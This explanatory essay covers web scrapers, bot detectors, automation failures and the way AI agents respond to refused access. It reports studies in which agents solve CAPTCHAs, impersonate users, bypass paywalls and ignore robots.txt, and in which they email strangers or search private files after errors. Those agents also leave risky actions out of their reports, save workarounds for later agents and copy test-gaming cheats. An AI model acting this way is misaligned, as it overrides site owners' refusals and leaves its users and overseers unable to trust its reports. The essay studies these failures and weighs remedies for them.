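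Some collectors now repair themselves. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) describes 320 questions whose answers come from small programs that read websites. When a program fails, an AI agent examines the page and rewrites the program. About 5% of the programs needed this during the evaluation, and the agent fixed every case the researchers observed. *Social-Annotate* (2026), a browser extension for researchers who collect social media posts, works similarly but gives its operators a summary of each change. Setting up a collector may also take little human work. *Beyond BeautifulSoup* (2026) tested ready-made AI tools on 35 sites and found that an agent could need only one prompt and fewer than five corrections.

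The two self-repairing collectors responded to redesigned pages, not to sites that had blocked them. Pope writes that some advanced attackers have partly automated the study of defences, but gives no examples. A contest in which both sides adapt to each other without human involvement is therefore plausible but poorly documented.

People still make the larger choices. A site's owner decides which scores lead to a block and whether to accept automatic updates, Cloudflare's staff can pause or reverse a change, and a scraper's operator chooses the target. But each of these choices affects a huge number of visits, and the person making it usually sees only totals.

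### Programs that react to one another

In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking $1.7 million and $2.2 million for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on the development of fruit flies. Each seller apparently used a program that read the other's price. About once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The other then set its own at 1.270589 times the new price, perhaps because that seller did not have the book and would have had to buy the rival's copy to fill an order. A full round multiplied both prices by:

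0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

If the starting price is *P* and the two multipliers are *a* and *b*, the price after *n* rounds is *P* × (*ab*)ⁿ, which grows without limit whenever *ab* is above 1. The more expensive copy went from $2.2 million on 8 April to $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, consistent with ten rounds of 27% growth. Then somebody noticed, and the cheaper copy fell to about $106. Each rule made some commercial sense, and neither seller could have found the problem by checking only their own rule.

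The stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 did more damage. It began with a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader could have managed the sale personally or given it to a specialist firm, but used a program. Each minute, the program offered 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and sold everything within 20 minutes.

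Other firms' high-speed programs bought many of these contracts and soon began to sell as well. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the price fell by about 3% between 2.41 and 2.44 p.m. The programs then passed the same contracts rapidly back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster, although there were few real buyers. An automatic check at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return.

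Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Staff had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. Old code on the eighth kept sending orders because it no longer registered that it had filled them. The fault lay in one firm's program rather than a loop between rivals, but it continued for a similar reason, since the program had nothing in it to make it stop.

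Websites and their visitors can form loops too. Suppose that *N* programs each request a page, that a site blocks a share *b* of all requests, and that every blocked request leads to *r* further attempts. The site then receives this many requests in total, as long as *rb* is below 1:

total = *N* ÷ (1 − *rb*)

If each program retries once after every block, blocking half of all requests doubles the traffic, and blocking 90% multiplies it by ten. With two retries per block, traffic grows without limit at 50%. A site that responds to heavy load by blocking more visitors could therefore increase the load. This simplified model and the three cases above, which come from shops and markets, show how quickly such loops can grow, but not how often they arise between scrapers and defences.

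### Why the remaining supervisor performs badly

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why keeping someone on duty to step in often works less well than a company hopes. Bainbridge, a psychologist, studied industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over in an emergency.

Even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Skills also fade without practice, so an operator who has only watched for months will have lost some by the time something goes wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual. Operators who controlled a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for that. And if a company installs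 a computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 shows how hard it can be to take over from an automated defence. Its bot management uses a file of the traits its model examines, which software regenerates every five minutes and sends to every machine in the network. That morning, a database change filled the file with duplicates and pushed it over a 200-trait limit. The software that handles customers' traffic then crashed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages.

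Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline the same day. The first errors reached visitors at 11:28. An automated test caught the problem at 11:31, and staff began investigating a minute later, but they did not stop the faulty files until 14:24. The change had reached only part of the database at first, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing. This looked like an attack, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, happened to go down too. After the repair, a backlog of logins and retries slowed the customers' control panel for most of another hour.

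The staff were attentive and skilled, so only part of Bainbridge's account applies. It still took them almost three hours to understand what the automated system had just done. At Knight, staff made things worse by hastily removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old code there too. Knight's systems had also sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

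### Blocked without a reason

Pope argues that a defence should give attackers as little feedback as possible. Cloudflare's detector can recognise a bot without visibly reacting, and the disposable rules would disappear before anyone could work them out. But a person the detector mistakes for a bot gets no feedback either. By the time they complain, the rule that blocked them may no longer exist.

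During the 2025 outage, Cloudflare's older traffic software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Sites that blocked low scores turned away large numbers of real people. Those visitors had done nothing unusual, and no change to their browsers would have helped. Cloudflare's staff noticed because the whole network was failing, but a false positive that affects a few hundred people with an uncommon browser would not cause the same alarm.

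Under Cloudflare's plan, a site's owner can report a wrongly scored visitor, and the detector will learn from the correction, but the visitor has to persuade the owner first. Suppose a faulty rule blocks 1,000 people across 500 sites, and 20 of those people complain, nearly all to different sites. Each owner may reasonably treat a single complaint as a fluke. Only Cloudflare could see the pattern, and only if the owners passed the complaints on. Wrongly blocked visitors who leave without complaining never enter the training data as mistakes.

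Users of web agents have even less information, because a site may slow an agent down or show it less content without refusing it. Pattison and colleagues write that platforms block and degrade agents "often in secret". They suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission could treat this as deception if a service sells what looks like full access and silently limits the customer's agent. Nobody seems to have tested that theory in court, and it would do little to help someone reading a free page.

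### When an agent treats a refusal as an obstacle

If a user asks an agent to fetch a report, and the agent finds a way around the site's refusal to provide it, the user has not chosen to override that refusal and may never learn of it.

*AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving 13 AI models tasks that began with a link to a blocked page. The barriers included paywalls, logins, CAPTCHAs, bans on bots and dead links. Some tasks used invented sites and others used recorded copies of real ones. An agent could succeed legitimately, for example by finding a free copy published by a university, or by telling the user that it could not get in. The researchers counted it as a violation if the agent solved a CAPTCHA for the user, pretended to be something else, extracted hidden paywalled text or ignored robots.txt.

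| Measure | Invented sites | Recorded real sites |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, no barrier | 89.4% | – |
| Average success, with barrier | 43.7% | 63.4% |
| Average rate of violations | 11.0% | 17.7% |
| Lowest rate for any model | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Highest rate for any model | 28.7% | 42.1% |

Models that were better at finding another source did not always commit fewer violations. Between a small Qwen model and a larger one, recovery rose from 11.1% to 45.8% on the invented sites, and violations rose from 7.3% to 13.6%. Many agents also rarely asked the user for help, even when only the user could unlock the page. The researchers had not told the agents the rules that defined a violation, and companies disagree about some of those rules, such as whether robots.txt applies to a user's agent. The wide range between models is therefore more informative than the averages.

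Fayolle and colleagues saw a similar range of behavior on their test sites, where agents were instructed to give up after one retry. An agent based on Claude declined to solve one type of CAPTCHA in 20 attempts. Another agent reloaded the page over and over, or tried to open an account with made-up details.

An ordinary error can have the same effect as a refusal. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) ran agents 2,000 times on simple tasks in which something went wrong, such as a missing file or a site that limited requests. In 64.9% of the runs, the agent did something the researchers rated as medium or high risk, such as searching private files or contacting strangers. In 406 successful runs without an error, they found one medium-risk action and no high-risk ones. One agent was trying to get a public data file from a site that was limiting its requests. It found the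 site owner's CV and sent the owner an unsolicited email.

The 64.9% does not measure how often agents override refusals, because several tasks involved files on the user's own computer, and for GPT-5, the most heavily tested model, more than half of the runs with errors concerned a missing web page. The disclosure finding matters more here. The agents left 41% of the risky actions they had completed out of their final reports, so a user who reads only the report will often not know what the agent did.

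### Can cheating spread between agents?

Companies increasingly run agents in groups that share their work, which might let one agent's bad habit spread to the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code contained a mistake that made every correct solution fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the test and told them to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made its code pass anyway.

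The rates below are for one OpenAI model. They come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same kind of cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

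Vaid suggests that agents may read the word "accepted" as permission, and that the cheat shows them a method that passes the test. Both probably contribute, because the label made a large difference but many agents copied even a rejected cheat. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Cheating did not spread to every problem or every model. When the agents in those networks moved on to another problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In 84 attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat that the system had accepted, and it reported the faulty test each time. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did. Warnings from honest agents helped most if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that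 the system had already accepted.

The agents in these experiments were writing code, not visiting websites, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most cases. The rule also came from the agents' own instructions, whereas a site's refusal comes from a third party. Competing companies' scrapers have no shared record to copy from. The result is more relevant to a single company's agents, if they share notes on how to reach particular sites. A page retrieved through a workaround could then have much the same effect as the "accepted" label.

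A pilot by Jha and colleagues provides one small sign that agents may leave such notes. An agent got around a network block and saved a description of its method in a memory that later agents would read. Its final answer mentioned the workaround but not the saved note. To find out whether workarounds spread this way, researchers could give groups of web agents a shared record of sites that had refused them, vary whether the record included a successful workaround, and count how many agents used it.

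### Who is responsible?

While setting up their study, Jha and colleagues asked an agent to open a text file on a researcher's website. The file did not exist, so the agent searched more and more widely and eventually collected every text file in the researcher's public code repositories. One contained a well-known AI safety test that included requests for help with biological weapons. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the agent's account and reported it to the billing contact. The matter reached the university's administration and campus security.

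The user had asked for a harmless file, and the site had correctly reported that it had no such page. The developer had not told the agent to collect anything about weapons. OpenAI had reason to treat the material as suspicious. Each party acted defensibly, so it is hard to say who should be held responsible for the result.

Pattison and colleagues would apply the law of agency, under which a representative who exceeds their authority wrongs the person they represent. That works for an agent that secretly collects training data for its developer. It is less helpful when an agent pursues the user's goal by means the user would have rejected, because users seldom spell out what they would reject. American hacking law currently appears to hold the user responsible, at least for agents built like Perplexity's.

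It would be more sensible to hold responsible whoever could have prevented the harm. Usually that is the developer, who decides what every copy of the agent does after a site refuses it. A user who sees the refusal and tells the agent to continue should answer for that choice. A site owner who hides the refusal has a weaker complaint if the agent carries on.

### Would people do better?

Cloudflare examines more than a trillion requests a day. A reviewer who judged one request per second for eight hours would get through 28,800, so reviewing them all would take about 35 million people. Bainbridge wrote that if a failure can develop within seconds, the response must be automatic, and that if designers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system.

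Blocking by hand is also often cruder than automated scoring. The University of North Carolina's libraries blocked all of China and then Brazil, and the Fedora project blocked Brazil too. Conscientious people made these decisions under pressure, but they excluded whole countries because of some of the traffic. An automated detector can at least assess visitors individually. Cloudflare can also test a new version of its detector on live traffic before it affects anyone, which isn't possible with an administrator's judgement.

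These are good reasons to automate individual decisions, but the results may still be unfair. If thousands of sites use the same detector, the unusual visitors it consistently misjudges are locked out of all of them, whereas separate administrators make different mistakes. Comparing detectors with administrators would require false-positive rates for both on the same traffic, and no vendor seems to have published such a comparison.

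### What can act in time?

If nobody can review each decision, a safeguard has to work without a reviewer or make up for the harm afterwards. The usual proposals differ mainly in how quickly they take effect:

| Remedy | Takes effect | Can catch | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | At once | An agent that collects or retries too fast | Slow collection, or one harmful act |
| Automatic halt | Within seconds or minutes | A sudden change from normal | Gradual change, or harm below the threshold |
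| Rule to stop and ask | Before the agent continues | A refusal the agent can recognise | A hidden refusal, or a user who approves everything |
| Appeal | After hours or days | A wrongful block | People who do not know about the block |
| Log | When somebody reads it | What the agent did, and for whom | The harm already done |
| Incident report | After days or months | A fault that others may share | The incident itself |

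**Rate limits** would break the retry loop described above. If each program may retry only once, traffic cannot grow without limit unless the site blocks everything. Developers could also end any run that takes far more steps than usual, since Jha and colleagues found that runs with risky behaviour were longer. But their preliminary analysis suggests that this cut-off also stops many agents from finishing useful work.

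**Automatic halts** need a good definition of abnormal trading. After the flash crash, American exchanges began to pause a stock for five minutes after a 10% price move within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The 3% fall in index futures would not have met that threshold, though it was soon followed by a halt under the futures exchange's separate five-second check. At Knight's average rate of loss, an automatic loss limit of $20 million would have stopped trading in about two minutes.

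A bot detector could return to its previous version whenever the share of blocked visits jumps. This might have limited Cloudflare's November 2025 outage to minutes, since the last good file was at most a few cycles old. Cloudflare promised more switches for turning features off across its network, and stricter checks on the files its systems generate. The checks would help more in a similar case, because staff can use a switch only after they know which feature to turn off. A site also has to decide what happens while its detector is down. Pope writes that customers can live with an occasional bot, but that wrongly refusing a real visitor is the serious failure. By that reasoning, most sites should let everyone in temporarily, but keep stricter rules for logins and payments.

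Logs and reports mainly help with the next incident. The program that carries out an agent's actions should keep the log, since Jha and colleagues' agents left so much out of their own summaries. Cloudflare explained its outage within a day. The American regulators' full findings on the flash crash came out on 30 September, almost five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. But the regulators could compel firms to hand over records, while Cloudflare chose what to publish about itself.

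Visitors can appeal a block only if they know about it. A site could show them a reference number and a way to reach a person without revealing which signal caused the block. Scrapers would also learn that the site had recognised them, which is the feedback Pope wants to deny them. A site might therefore limit these notices to pages where a mistaken block would do more harm, such as a checkout or a benefits application.

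A rule that agents stop and ask when refused would take effect before any harm was done, and it need not make them less useful. When Liu and colleagues gave one model explicit access rules and a checklist for its final report, its violations on the invented sites fell from 11.0% to 8.3%, while its success rate rose from 57.8% to 70.7%. Most violations remained, so instructions alone are not enough. A developer could build the rule into the software that carries out the agent's actions, so that it stops after a refusal whatever the model proposes. The agent could still look for a legitimate copy elsewhere. If it asked too often, though, users would probably start approving requests without reading them, much as Bainbridge's operators could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

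Such a rule also depends on the site refusing clearly. If the site silently slows an agent down or sends it into a maze of decoys, the agent has no refusal to stop at or report to its user. Sites that hide their defences to delay scrapers therefore also make it harder for well-behaved agents to comply.
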